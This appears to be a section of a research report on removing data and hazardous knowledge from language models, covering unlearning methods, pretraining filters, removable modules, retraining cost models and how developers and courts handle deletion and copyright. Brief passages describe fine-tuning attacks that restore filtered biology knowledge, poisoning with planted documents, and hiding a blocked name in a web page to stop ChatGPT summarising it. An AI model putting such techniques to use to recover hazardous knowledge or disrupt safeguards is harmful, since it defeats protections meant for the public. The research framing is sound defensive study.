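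Al Mahmud and colleagues first train a base model with differential privacy, which limits how much any single document can affect it. They either randomly replace names and other revealing phrases with similar ones before training, or cap each document's effect on a training step and add noise. They then fine-tune this protected model on the original text to recover the ability lost to the protection. When a demand arrives, they return to the protected model and fine-tune it again on everything except the forget set. This costs about half as much as retraining from scratch. For a model that costs $800 million to retrain, each round of demands would still cost about $400 million, and the developer has to keep the protected model indefinitely.

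The strength of this protection depends on ε, the tolerance in the definition of approximate unlearning. Adding or removing one document can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, which is 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 22,000 when ε is 10. The inventors of differential privacy recommend an ε of at most 1. Al Mahmud and colleagues argue that this is enough for the GDPR, which doesn't apply to anonymous data, and that the law doesn't require complete removal.

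The argument works better for a single document than for the 40 pages, because the limit covers one document at a time and the exponents add up when several contain the same address. If ε is 1 for each page, the factor for all 40 is e^40, or more than 10^17, which is too large to guarantee anything in practice. Removing duplicates before training would help, but only with the copies the developer can find.

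Publishers and other large data owners could each have their own part of a mixture-of-experts model. In FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, each owner starts from a shared public model and trains an expert on its own documents. The institute can then combine the experts without collecting the documents in one place. If an owner withdraws, the operator switches off that expert and the rest of the model keeps working. This would be useful when a newspaper's licence runs out, although quotations and copies of its articles would remain in the public data.

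The shared model matters a great deal. DEMix, an earlier design, gives each subject its own expert but has no shared model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found that DEMix does poorly when some subjects have much less text than others, because every expert has to learn basic language separately.

### Filtering hazardous knowledge before pretraining

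A developer doesn't know in advance which people will ask it to remove their addresses, but it can be fairly sure from the start that its model shouldn't help with biological weapons, so it can leave the relevant text out of the training data.

O'Brien and colleagues, whose word list and classifier for dangerous biology were described earlier, trained models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. The classifier needed only 0.83% as many operations as the training, but its share of chip time was larger. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $5,760, perhaps 16% of the cost of training one of the models. But the cost of filtering depends on the amount of text and hardly at all on the size of the model. Filtering 42 trillion tokens would cost about $440,000, a tiny fraction of $800 million.

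The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated knowledge, and they were hard to retrain for harm. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant papers across 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected after pretraining. One later protection, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's activations on dangerous text. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles undid it, but the same training did not undo the protection from filtering.

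The attack took 17 hours on two chips, which costs roughly $100. That price would not stop anyone, but the difficulty of finding the right text might. O'Brien and colleagues used documents from the WMDP project, which spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and those documents are fairly harmless stand-ins for hazardous text.

Filters miss some of the documents they should remove and flag others that are harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology classifier caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but 56% of those it flagged were harmless. Filtering smaller pieces of text discards less harmless material. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens about medicine and kept the rest of each document. This weakened the models' medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, with less harm to other abilities. Their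 largest filtered models predicted medical text only about as well as unfiltered models trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

Rathi and Radford also found that filtering became more effective as models grew, over a hundredfold range of sizes. Roland and colleagues saw the same trend between 50 million and 5 billion weights. They suspect that small models improve on every subject mainly by learning general language, which a filter leaves in place, while larger models gain more from the specialised text. But Shilov and colleagues worry that a larger model could learn something dangerous from the few documents a filter misses. They cite research in which about the same number of planted documents could corrupt models of any size. Planted documents only have to teach a model one simple trick, and virology takes more learning than that, so the direct measurements of filtering seem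 the better guide for now.

AI companies have had weaker results. In 2025, Anthropic researchers filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data. This moved the model's score on a test of harmful knowledge only about a third of the way towards random guessing, though Roland and colleagues describe the filter as highly effective.

O'Brien and colleagues report that by August 2025, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. None of them had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the results. Anthropic mentioned its filtering in the documentation for Claude Opus 4, but the filtering was evidently not enough for it to rule out that the model could give substantial help with biological or chemical weapons.

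Filtering training data also seems to work only for knowledge, not for behavior such as toxicity. Other researchers have trained models without toxic text, and some of these models were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that explaining a laboratory technique requires precise facts from a small set of documents, whereas a model can be rude without having read any particular text.

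### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filtering removes the knowledge for everyone, including people who develop vaccines. A developer that wants one version of its model with virology and another without has to train twice, and two runs of the size used here would cost $1.6 billion. Knowledge localisation aims to produce both versions from one run by steering what the model learns about a subject into weights that the developer can later delete. Cloud and colleagues introduced the approach in 2024 as gradient routing.

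Shilov and colleagues tested an improved version on a model of 254 million weights that learned from English Wikipedia, with biology as the stand-in for a dangerous subject. They reserved a small group of weights in every layer for biology and treated three kinds of article differently:

- For an article labelled as biology, the program works out the training step as usual but applies it only to the reserved weights.
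- For an article clearly about something else, it sets the reserved weights to zero for that step, so that the others learn to work without them.
- For the remaining articles, it trains all the weights normally.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. This method took 5–6% more computing to learn general knowledge, which would add $40–48 million to the cost of the $800 million run.

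To see whether the knowledge had really gone, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned several models until each predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything:

| How they removed biology | Biology tokens needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Editing the finished model with RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and the environment | 92 million |
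| Localisation | 92 million |

Localisation therefore did about as well as a strict filter and kept some of the chemistry and medicine that the strict filter threw away.

Localisation also works better than filtering when some labels are missing. In another test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. With a filter, the model would have learned from all of that text. With localisation, it learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens. The reserved weights had already specialised in Spanish, so the unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those weights too. A smaller proportion leaked into the other weights as the models grew, but the largest model tested had only 64 million weights.

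Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to every layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. If *h* is the input to this part of a layer, the output is

*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂ · *E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*₅ · *E*₅(*h*)

where *E*₁ is the general core, the other *E*s are the modules, and each *m* is 1 or 0. Setting the *m* for virology to 0 switches virology off. One training run can thus supply a general version and a version for each specialism, where filtering would need five runs. A company could give only approved laboratories access to the virology module, or delete the module before publishing the weights.

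GRAM came close to filtering in a model of 800 million weights. It also resisted fine-tuning about as well, although this test used only half a million tokens per subject. But removal can be modest at this scale. When half the training data had no labels, Roland and colleagues found that the GRAM model still predicted text on the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, compared with 85% for filtering.

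Switching off a module is not exact removal, because about half of the specialised batches in these experiments also updated the core, so some virology stayed behind. LoRA adapters avoid this if the labels are right, because they sit on top of a base model trained only on general text. In the main comparison, the adapters did about as well as GRAM. They did worse when several were switched on together, and they were no better than filtering when labels were missing.

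Before training, the developer has to choose which subjects to separate. Roland and colleagues tried up to 20 categories of children's story, which stayed reasonably well separated, but a developer could not set aside a module for every person who might later object to a web page. They mention related work by Ghosal and colleagues that confines large numbers of individual facts to removable weights, so far at a single model size. The developer would still need to recognise those facts in advance.

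The largest experiments with gradient routing, in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), used models with 8 billion weights for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for fine-tuning. They trained removable adapters on finished base models, so they don't show that the method can separate knowledge during pretraining at that size. Roland and colleagues ran what is still the largest pretraining test, on a single GRAM model with 5 billion weights. They don't know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation, and a frontier developer would find out only after paying for pretraining.

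## What happens to costs as demands accumulate

A single removal demand rarely justifies an $800 million retraining run, but one run can satisfy every demand that has arrived since the last. The cost per demand therefore falls as demands accumulate, provided people can wait. Editing the weights costs little each time, but the damage to the model's other abilities tends to grow with each edit.

### How often to retrain

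Suppose removal demands arrive at a steady rate of λ a month. Each one costs the developer *h* a month while it is pending, in fines, legal fees, lost customers or any harm the developer has to pay for. A retraining run costs *R* and clears all of them. If the developer retrains every *T* months, λ*T* demands arrive between runs and wait *T*/2 months on average, so the average monthly cost is

*R*/*T* + λ*hT*/2

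Retraining often makes the first term large, and retraining rarely makes the second large. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives a best interval of

*T*\* = √(2*R*/(λ*h*))

Shops use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock. As an illustration, the table applies it to a training run that costs $800 million and to 10,000 demands a month, about a fifth of the rate at which people asked Google to delist web addresses.

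| Monthly cost of a pending demand | Best interval between runs | Average monthly cost | Cost per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 126 months | $12.6 million | $1,260 |
| $1,000 | 12.6 months | $126 million | $12,600 |
| $10,000 | 4 months | $400 million | $40,000 |

Because of the square root, four times as many demands would halve the best interval and double the monthly cost, so each demand would cost half as much to satisfy.

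Suppose the developer trains a new base model every *N* months anyway and leaves the material out of it. An extra run halfway between two models would save λ*hN*²/4 in waiting costs, which exceeds *R* only if *N* is more than about 1.4 times *T*\*. So if new models are less than *T*\* apart, removal waits for the next model instead of triggering an extra run. With one new model a year and 10,000 demands a month, an extra run would be worthwhile only if each pending demand cost the developer more than about $2,200 a month.

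If the developer bears only a hundredth of the harm to the people waiting, it will wait ten times as long as it should. An output filter can justify a longer wait because it reduces the harm itself. A filter that prevents 99% of the harm might reduce *h* from $1,000 to $10, which would lengthen the best interval from about a year to more than ten years.

*ICCU* (2026) considers it impractical to update a model after every request and assumes that developers process requests in periodic batches. A strict legal deadline would make batching harder. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks for removal, and Bob, who asks 31 days later. If the developer must fulfil each request within 30 days, it can't process the two together.

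The GDPR's one-month deadline applies only to replying to a demand. If courts also required retraining within a month, the developer in the table would spend $9.6 billion a year on retraining, or $80,000 per demand.

### Where the simple model fails

The averages don't show when one demand costs far more than the others. If the next base model is six months away, an order that costs the developer more than $133 million a month until then justifies its own training run, which would also meet all the other outstanding demands. A model deletion order can be even more expensive, because the developer has to withdraw the model. If the model earns $1 billion a month and has no replacement, the developer would lose about $2.8 billion during an 84-day run, more than three times the cost of the run.

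The formula also assumes that each new model replaces the old one. But a developer may keep an older model available for customers who have built products on it, and models with published weights may remain available indefinitely. If new models appear every year and each stays in service for a year after its successor arrives, the average wait until the last affected model disappears is 18 months instead of six. Waiting costs then triple unless the developer retrains the old model as well.

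Demands can come in bursts, for example after a news story about a chatbot that reveals addresses, or when a collecting society automates its prompts. Some bursts could be hostile, and *FIT to Forget* (2026) includes large volumes of malicious requests among the risks it considers. A fixed schedule works badly for bursts. The developer could instead keep a running total of waiting costs since the last run and retrain when it reaches *R*. If demands arrive steadily, this gives exactly the interval *T*\*. If 100,000 extra demands arrived just after a run, each adding $1,000 a month in waiting costs, the developer would retrain after about six months instead of 12.6.

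Finally, retraining takes time. A demand that arrives after a run has started generally has to wait for the next one, so an 84-day run adds 84 days to the average wait. If a developer retrained every four months, the average wait would be 4.8 months instead of two. If each month of delay costs $10,000 per demand, the extra wait costs $276 million a month. Retraining more often can't reduce this part of the wait, so the best interval stays the same. Monthly retraining would also require nearly three runs at once, each on 200,000 chips.

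### Stacking edits

A developer could avoid most of this waiting by editing the model whenever a demand arrives. At the earlier estimate of $540 per edit, 10,000 edits a month would cost $5.4 million, a small fraction of the $126 million in the table's middle row. But the developer also has to test the edits. If it tuned each one by testing 80 candidates, at $18,000 per edit, the tests would cost $180 million a month, so it would probably batch demands for editing too.

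Repeated removals can also make a model worse. MUSE, a set of tests for unlearning methods, includes one for how well a method handles successive removals, which Lee and colleagues call sustainability. They fine-tuned a model of 7 billion weights on BBC news articles, then divided 3.3 million tokens of those articles into four parts and removed them one after another, using gradient ascent, NPO and versions of both with a retain term. After each removal, they asked the model about articles it was supposed to retain. Its scores tended to fall significantly each time.

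Batching the edits did not solve the problem. The scores fell as Lee and colleagues removed more news at once, and were lowest at 3.3 million tokens. If 10,000 people a month each asked a developer to remove 40 pages, at 1,000 tokens a page, one monthly batch would contain 400 million tokens, about 120 times as many.

*A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) reran the sustainability test and got a better result. Both a new method and a version of NPO preserved the model's abilities well through all four requests. The main difference from the original test was that both methods used pretraining text, which frontier developers have plenty of, to protect the model's existing knowledge. The rerun also fixed the number of training steps, because the original paper did not say when each edit had stopped, so the two experiments are not perfectly comparable. Still, some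 of the decline that Lee and colleagues saw probably came from protecting too narrow a range of knowledge.

Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, identify two reasons why repeated edits do damage. First, each edit removes some of the model's ability, and these losses add up. Second, an edit also weakens the model's memory of similar material that nobody has yet asked to remove. When a request to remove that material comes, the model has already partly forgotten it, so an edit of the usual strength is too strong.

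To test the second explanation, the researchers removed five groups of invented authors from a model in sequence, using NPO with a retain term. The probability the model gave to correct answers about authors in later groups dropped substantially before those groups were targeted. The researchers then removed each group separately from the original model, editing until it had forgotten roughly as much as in the sequence. These separate edits did less damage than the sequence.

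Their own method, ALKN, first trains a copy of the model to know the unwanted material better. It then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights:

*w*(new) = *w* − *k* · (*w*(copy) − *w*)

where *k* sets the strength of the edit. ALKN trains the copy less hard on material that the model has half forgotten. It also steers each request towards weights that earlier requests left alone, and makes smaller changes to any that they have already altered.

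The table shows the general ability of Phi-1.5, a small language model, after one, three and five requests. Each request covered four invented authors, and the model started with a score of 0.52.

| Method | After 1 request | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Subtraction without ALKN's adjustments | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
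| ALKN | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

ALKN did much better than the others, but the model still lost 13% of its ability when ALKN removed 20 authors. If the loss continued at the same rate, a model edited once a month would have about 71% of its original ability left after a year. Wuerkaixi and colleagues also removed three Harry Potter books in turn from a 7-billion-weight model. NPO with a retain term reduced both measures of remaining ability to zero. ALKN kept about two-thirds of the original score on one measure and almost three-quarters on the other, which would still be an unacceptable loss in a commercial product.

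*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) argues that edits for different requests can affect the same answers even when they change different weights, since every answer depends on many weights at once. In its experiments, ALKN did not maintain both forgetting and general ability as requests accumulated. The paper's own method restricts the direction of each edit. To a first approximation, a small step *s* changes the loss for an earlier request by *g* · *s*, where *g* is the gradient of that loss. If *s* is at right angles to *g*, the product is zero and the earlier removal stays in place. In two sets of tests, this method preserved more ability than existing methods for repeated removal.

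Some of the difficulty comes from the tests themselves. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) notes that protecting a model gets harder with each step partly because less data remains to protect it with. That matters in TOFU, which has only 200 invented authors, but a frontier developer that deletes a few million pages still has billions left. The models in these experiments are also small, and some earlier evidence suggests that larger ones tolerate edits better. On the other hand, none of these sequences had more than five requests, and a developer might receive that many within a few hours.

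Repeated editing also gives the developer a reason to keep its training data. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies methods that use only the trained model and the examples to be forgotten. It shows that two datasets can produce the same model and yet require very different models after the same deletion. As a simple illustration, suppose a model stores only the largest number in its training data. It stores 10 whether the data is 3 and 10 or 9 and 10. After someone deletes the 10, the model should store 3 in the first case and 9 in the second, but it contains no information that distinguishes the two cases.

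### Eight requests to an image classifier

Applying one edit after another has worked better in image classifiers. In *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*, Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) handled eight successive requests, each to remove 1,000 images from a classifier trained on 50,000. Their method, SALA, gives every image two targets: the score it would typically get from a classifier trained on it, and the score it would typically get from one that was not. Each edit moves the deleted images' scores towards the second target and keeps the other images' scores near the first.

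Working out the targets can take a great deal of computation, because the standard version of SALA trains dozens of extra classifiers on different parts of the data. A variant, SALA-SMSE, needs less because it obtains the targets while training the original classifier. It trains two copies on different halves of the data for most of the run, so that each image is new to one of them, and then merges the copies.

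| Method | Preparation | After 1 request | After 8 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining after every request | 0 seconds | 1,265 seconds | 9,854 seconds |
| SALA | 46,212 seconds | 46,419 seconds | 47,715 seconds |
| SALA-SMSE | 50 seconds | 111 seconds | 461 seconds |

The times are cumulative and leave out the original training. SALA-SMSE was 21 times as fast as repeated retraining. Standard SALA took about 188 seconds per request once it had its targets, but preparing them took so long that its total time was still longer than retraining's. At these rates, its total would fall below retraining's at the 45th request, when the developer would have deleted 45,000 of the 50,000 images. For a frontier model, the same preparation would cost as much as 36 retraining runs, or about $29 billion.

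After eight requests, the classifier edited with SALA-SMSE recognised 94.3% of new images, compared with 93.7% for a retrained one. Xiao and colleagues also measured how far the edited classifier's scores for individual images differed from those of retrained classifiers, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was 0.35 after the first request and 0.29 after the eighth, so it did not grow as edits accumulated, but the edited classifier was never very close to a retrained one.

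The comparison also favors editing because it assumes that the developer retrains separately for each request. One retraining run for all 8,000 images would take roughly 1,200 to 1,600 seconds, only about three times as long as the eight edits. A developer can also use SALA-SMSE only if it planned for removal before training. For a model that already exists, the developer would have to do the extra training runs or use a method without these targets.

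### How many deletions a guarantee can absorb

Some editing methods come with a mathematical guarantee that the edited model is close to a retrained one, within the tolerances ε and δ. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) defines such a method's deletion capacity as the largest number of records a developer can remove while the guarantee still holds and the model's expected error on new data stays within 0.01 of the best possible. Both conditions must hold for any choice of records, including the most damaging one.

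Even retraining has a limited capacity by this definition. Suppose a model estimates how often a coin lands heads from 1,000 recorded tosses, half of them heads, and its error is the squared difference between its estimate and the true rate of 50%. If 166 of the people who recorded heads withdraw, the estimate falls to about 40% and the error rises to just under 0.01. One more withdrawal from this group pushes the error over the limit. The developer has followed every request, but the remaining data is no longer representative.

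For methods that avoid retraining, the known capacity also depends on the number of weights, *d*. With *n* records, and leaving out constants and logarithms, methods based on differential privacy can absorb about

*n*/√*d*

deletions, and the method that Sekhari and colleagues designed can absorb about

*n*/*d*^(1/4)

For a model with 10,000 weights trained on a million records, differential privacy allows 10,000 deletions, while a method that can use the records people actually want removed allows 100,000. Differential privacy allows fewer because it has to hide the effect of every possible deletion in advance. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) later established the exact limits for methods based on differential privacy.

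When the capacity runs out, the developer has to retrain and start counting again. A guarantee therefore limits how long the developer can go between retraining runs. If 10,000 people a month each want 40 pages removed, a capacity of 100,000 pages lasts about a week.

The theory covers only convex losses, where training can't get stuck in a solution that is worse than the best one. Language models' losses aren't convex, so the formulas give only a rough sense of scale. For 42 billion pages and 2 trillion weights, the differential privacy formula gives about 30,000 pages, or two days of these demands. The other formula gives 35 million pages, enough for seven years. But according to *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024), the method behind it needs storage that grows with the square of the number of weights. For 2 trillion weights, that is around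 4×10^24 numbers.

The same paper describes a method whose capacity does not shrink as the number of weights grows. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, found an error in its analysis and proved a corrected guarantee. The method still works, but it is faster than retraining by only a logarithmic factor, a small speedup.

Regehr and colleagues also worked out the best accuracy that any method with a guarantee can achieve. After *m* deletions, the excess error is roughly

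1/*n* + (*m*/*n*)² · e^(−2ε/(*d*+2))

Retraining gives the same result without the last factor. With ε = 1 and *d* = 10,000 weights, that factor is 0.9998, so no guaranteed method can be noticeably more accurate than retraining. The factor makes a noticeable difference only when ε is much larger than *d*. Such a guarantee would let probabilities differ more than e^10,000-fold, which is no protection. In these settings, editing can save computing, but it can't avoid the loss of accuracy from having less data.

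### Paying people to leave their data in

A developer could also reduce the number of demands by paying people to withdraw them. Han, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Ignorance*, study this for a mobile network operator whose language model has learned from its customers' data. If customers leave in an amount *y*, the operator's cost is

*C*(*y*) = α · *A*(*y*) + β · *T*(*y*)

where *A* is the loss of accuracy, *T* is the time needed for retraining, and α and β set how much each matters. The accuracy loss grows exponentially with the amount of data removed. Retraining time is proportional to the amount left in, but it drops to zero if everyone leaves everything in, because the operator then has no reason to retrain. The first deletion is therefore the expensive one, as it is for a frontier model.

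The operator does not know how much each customer values privacy, so it announces a price per unit of data and raises it step by step. Customers decide how much data to leave in at each price. Once the operator has bought as much as it wants, it keeps quoting higher prices to see whether everyone would sell the rest. It buys the rest only if they all agree and the total price is less than the cost it would save.

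Han and colleagues simulated this scheme with ten customers. The combined benefit to the operator and customers was at least 99% of what an operator could achieve if it knew everyone's preferences and offered each customer a personal price. In the version where customers cared only about privacy, the total was about 1,988 units, compared with 1,329 if they all deleted everything. But when customers offered more data than the operator wanted to buy, the scheme achieved only 61% of the benefit of personal prices, because it bought from the wrong people.

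The 99% result is weak evidence about frontier models, because retraining is a small part of the cost in the default simulation. Retraining costs at most 17 units there, while deleting all the data raises the cost of lost accuracy from 150 units to about 1,106. For the 40 web pages, by contrast, the loss of accuracy is negligible and retraining costs $800 million. The 61% result comes from a simulation in which retraining is much more expensive, although accuracy mattered more there too.

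When retraining is the main cost, one person's refusal to settle can make paying everyone else useless. Suppose 10,000 people have pending demands and the developer offers each of them $5,000. If they all accept, the developer pays $50 million and avoids an $800 million retraining run. If 9,999 accept and one refuses, it spends almost $50 million and still has to retrain. The last person could therefore hold out for hundreds of millions. The developer can avoid wasting money by making its offers conditional on everyone accepting, but then nobody gets paid if one person refuses.

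Payments make more sense for a developer that intends to wait for its next model anyway. If each pending demand costs it $1,000 a month and the next model is six months away, it can pay each person up to $6,000 to drop their demand, whatever the others decide. But news of the payments would spread, and people who had never thought of asking for removal might ask just to be paid. Under the GDPR, people who have consented to the use of their data can withdraw that consent at any time, so a payment might only delay a demand.

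A licence already serves the same purpose for copyrighted works, and a publisher can negotiate a single licence for thousands of them. With hazardous knowledge, there is nobody suitable to pay, because the people a weapon might harm did not write the training documents.

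## Which removal standard developers choose, and why

A developer that considered only cost would answer one person's request with a filter or a small edit to the weights, then leave the data out of its next model. It would retrain early only when a demand could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. Large developers mostly behave this way, although they publicly discuss blocking and exclusion but say little about editing weights for individuals. Suno, the music company that lost to GEMA in Munich, has gone much further by replacing all its models.

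### What companies do with a deletion request

Someone whose home address appears in ChatGPT's answers can ask OpenAI to stop it appearing there. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, the company decides case by case, weighing privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. Applicants must prove their identity, give detailed reasons and link to chats that contain the information. If OpenAI approves the request, it keeps the information out of ChatGPT's responses. It makes no promise about the model's weights, so its approach counts as output suppression as defined in this report.

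Developers who ask for chats as evidence leave the person to find the leak. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, attackers who already had most of someone's details extracted the rest far more easily than attackers who had only a name. Someone who types in only their own name may therefore see nothing and have no chat to send, even though a stalker who knows more about them could get their address.

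Without waiting for removal requests, OpenAI also trains its models to decline when someone asks for private information such as an address, and it says it removes personal identifiers from training data "wherever possible".

Some of OpenAI's filters have been much cruder. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted criminal. Another was Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority, who said he had made a request under the GDPR. ChatGPT also refused to write "David Mayer", which OpenAI blamed on a tool that had flagged the name by mistake. The block applied only in ChatGPT. Programmers could still get the names from the same models through OpenAI's developer interface, so OpenAI had evidently left the weights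 alone. The filter also affected everyone else called Brian Hood, and anyone could stop ChatGPT from summarising a web page by hiding a blocked name in it.

Anthropic is unusually direct in saying that deleting a chat only excludes it from the training of future models. The company says the data will remain in models it has already trained and in training runs already under way.

Anthropic says it doesn't link personal data collected from the web to particular people, which limits its ability to find what it holds about any one of them. Much like OpenAI, it asks for the prompt and a screenshot of the response. The limit is real but partly financial, since searching all the training text of a frontier model would cost about $135,000 in computing by the earlier estimate.

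According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), people can object to Google's use of their data or ask it to correct inaccurate statements about them in Gemini's answers. Users can delete their chats, except those that human reviewers have already read to help improve Google's models, which Google keeps for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Google also removes duplicate text before training, which its *Generative AI and Privacy policy recommendations* describes as a way to make personal data less likely to appear in answers. That should help the person with the 40 web pages if the copies are similar enough for the software to match them.

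Meta began training on the public posts of adult Europeans in May 2025 and gave them a form to object. German regulators and consumer groups urged people to use it before training started, because a later objection would protect only against future training. Meta had also published the weights of its Llama models for years, and it cannot change the copies people have downloaded.

Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, defends these practices in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*. Kota writes that companies answer an erasure request by deleting the source data and excluding the person from future training runs, but don't retrain models that have already learned from that data. Microsoft sells AI services and would face large bills if regulators insisted on retraining. The article appeared on the website of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals whose members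 have to answer such requests.

Kota mainly argues that a company can guarantee and audit exclusion today, while unlearning is too unreliable to verify. Kota thinks retraining would add little privacy if the original training was lawful, the request concerns one person, and tests show that the model hasn't memorised the data. If any of these conditions fails, Kota would again consider a planned refresh of the model.

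The argument works best for a company's own records, such as a user's chats, which the company can find by account. It is weaker for web pages, because a company can exclude only the pages it finds. The address on 40 pages might also fail the memorisation test, and Kota's suggested remedy would still be a refresh on the company's schedule. Kota acknowledges that no regulator has tested the position in enforcement.

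### What copyright owners have settled for

Copyright owners have more money and better lawyers than most people who object to a web page, so their settlements are a better guide to what a developer will concede under pressure. The largest came in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by book authors. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 for each of roughly 480,000 books. It kept its models in use but agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of the final judgment (Andrews, *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*).

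The payment would cover nearly two of the $800 million retraining runs in the earlier example, but it doesn't show that Anthropic paid that much to keep its models. Judge William Alsup had already ruled that training on the books was lawful but keeping a pirated library was not. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Deletion Is Not Infringement* quotes the plaintiffs' lawyers as saying Anthropic certified that it had not trained any commercially released model on the pirated datasets. If that is correct, those models contained no pirated data for retraining to remove.

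Anthropic lost little by destroying the files, because it had since bought and scanned millions of printed books. The authors' lawyers still called the destruction an enormous victory, because the company had intended to keep the pirated copies "forever". Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild told Andrews that deletion also prevents anyone from using the files again by mistake. The law professor Edward Lee warned that creators may find it harder to prove that a company misused their work if the company has already destroyed its datasets.

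In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers sued over song lyrics that Claude had reproduced. They asked the court to stop Anthropic, while the case continued, from reproducing their lyrics in Claude's answers and from training future models on them. Before the court ruled, the parties settled the first request when Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails, as TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* describes. On the remaining request, the publishers told the judge that they weren't asking Anthropic to retrain its existing models or take them off the market, so they wanted their lyrics excluded only from future models.

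Judge Eumi Lee refused to order the ban in March 2025. The publishers hadn't said how many songs it would cover, and the list kept growing, so Anthropic would have had no definite way to tell whether it was complying. They also hadn't shown harm that money couldn't repair later. Most of the reputational damage they described came from Claude's outputs, an issue the parties had already dealt with. Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* emphasises that technical difficulty didn't decide the matter. A request covering a shorter, fixed list of songs might have fared better, at least on the question of scope. The ruling was preliminary and left open whether the training was lawful.

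The agreement on outputs also weakened the publishers' case for anything stricter, because the harm that remained once the guardrails were in place was harder to see and easier to measure in dollars. A developer that blocks outputs promptly may therefore avoid having to do more, even though the lyrics remain in its weights.

US law lets copyright owners claim fixed damages instead of proving their losses, usually $750 to $30,000 per work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The table compares a case over 500 songs with a much larger one against Suno. Fortune (2026) reports that Universal and Sony asked in 2026 to add more than 61,000 songs to the Suno case, and that Suno asked the court to stop them.

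| Songs | At $750 each | At $30,000 | At $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $375,000 | $15 million | $75 million |
| 61,000 | $46 million | $1.8 billion | $9.2 billion |

For 500 songs, a developer would rather pay the maximum damages than spend $800 million on retraining. For 61,000 songs, it could owe far more than retraining costs. Retraining would stop new claims from building up, but the developer would still owe any damages for what it had already done.

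### Suno replaces its models and Udio waits

Suno settled with Warner Music in November 2025 and agreed to retire its existing models (Constantin, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, 2026). On 9 September 2026 it released version 6, in three variants, and announced that it would retire the older models the same day. Its product chief, Jack Brody, said the new models were "trained entirely from scratch" on different data, with nothing from Universal or Sony (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG*, 2026).

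This is the clearest example so far of a well-known generative AI company rebuilding its models without disputed material, but it may still fall slightly short of exact removal. Besides licensed music, Suno used records of which song users preferred when the service made two versions. The older models presumably made most of those songs. MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music* reports that Suno had trained those models on tens of millions of recordings, including copyrighted ones. A preference between two songs carries far less information than a recording, but a model that had never been trained on the disputed music would have given users different songs to choose between.

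Retiring a model also doesn't necessarily mean destroying its weights. Licences for recordings may not settle every claim about the compositions, which often have different owners. GEMA's case concerned compositions.

Suno also kept an output filter, which still blocks prompts that ask directly for a known song or an imitation of a known artist, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Retraining did not end its legal troubles. Universal and Sony are still suing over the old models, and Suno admitted on 1 September that it had obtained training audio from YouTube. The music publisher Round Hill wants damages that it says could exceed $1 billion.

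Suno could replace its models partly because they were cheap. Blunt Magazine reports that an investor presentation showed Suno had spent just over $32 million on computing since January 2024, and $2,000 on data. The $32 million covers running the models as well as training them, so any single training run in that period must have cost less. The full amount is about 4% of the cost of the $800 million frontier run. Suno's revenue had passed $300 million a year by February 2026, and at that rate $32 million equals about 39 days of revenue. The cost of version 6 is not public and may be higher.

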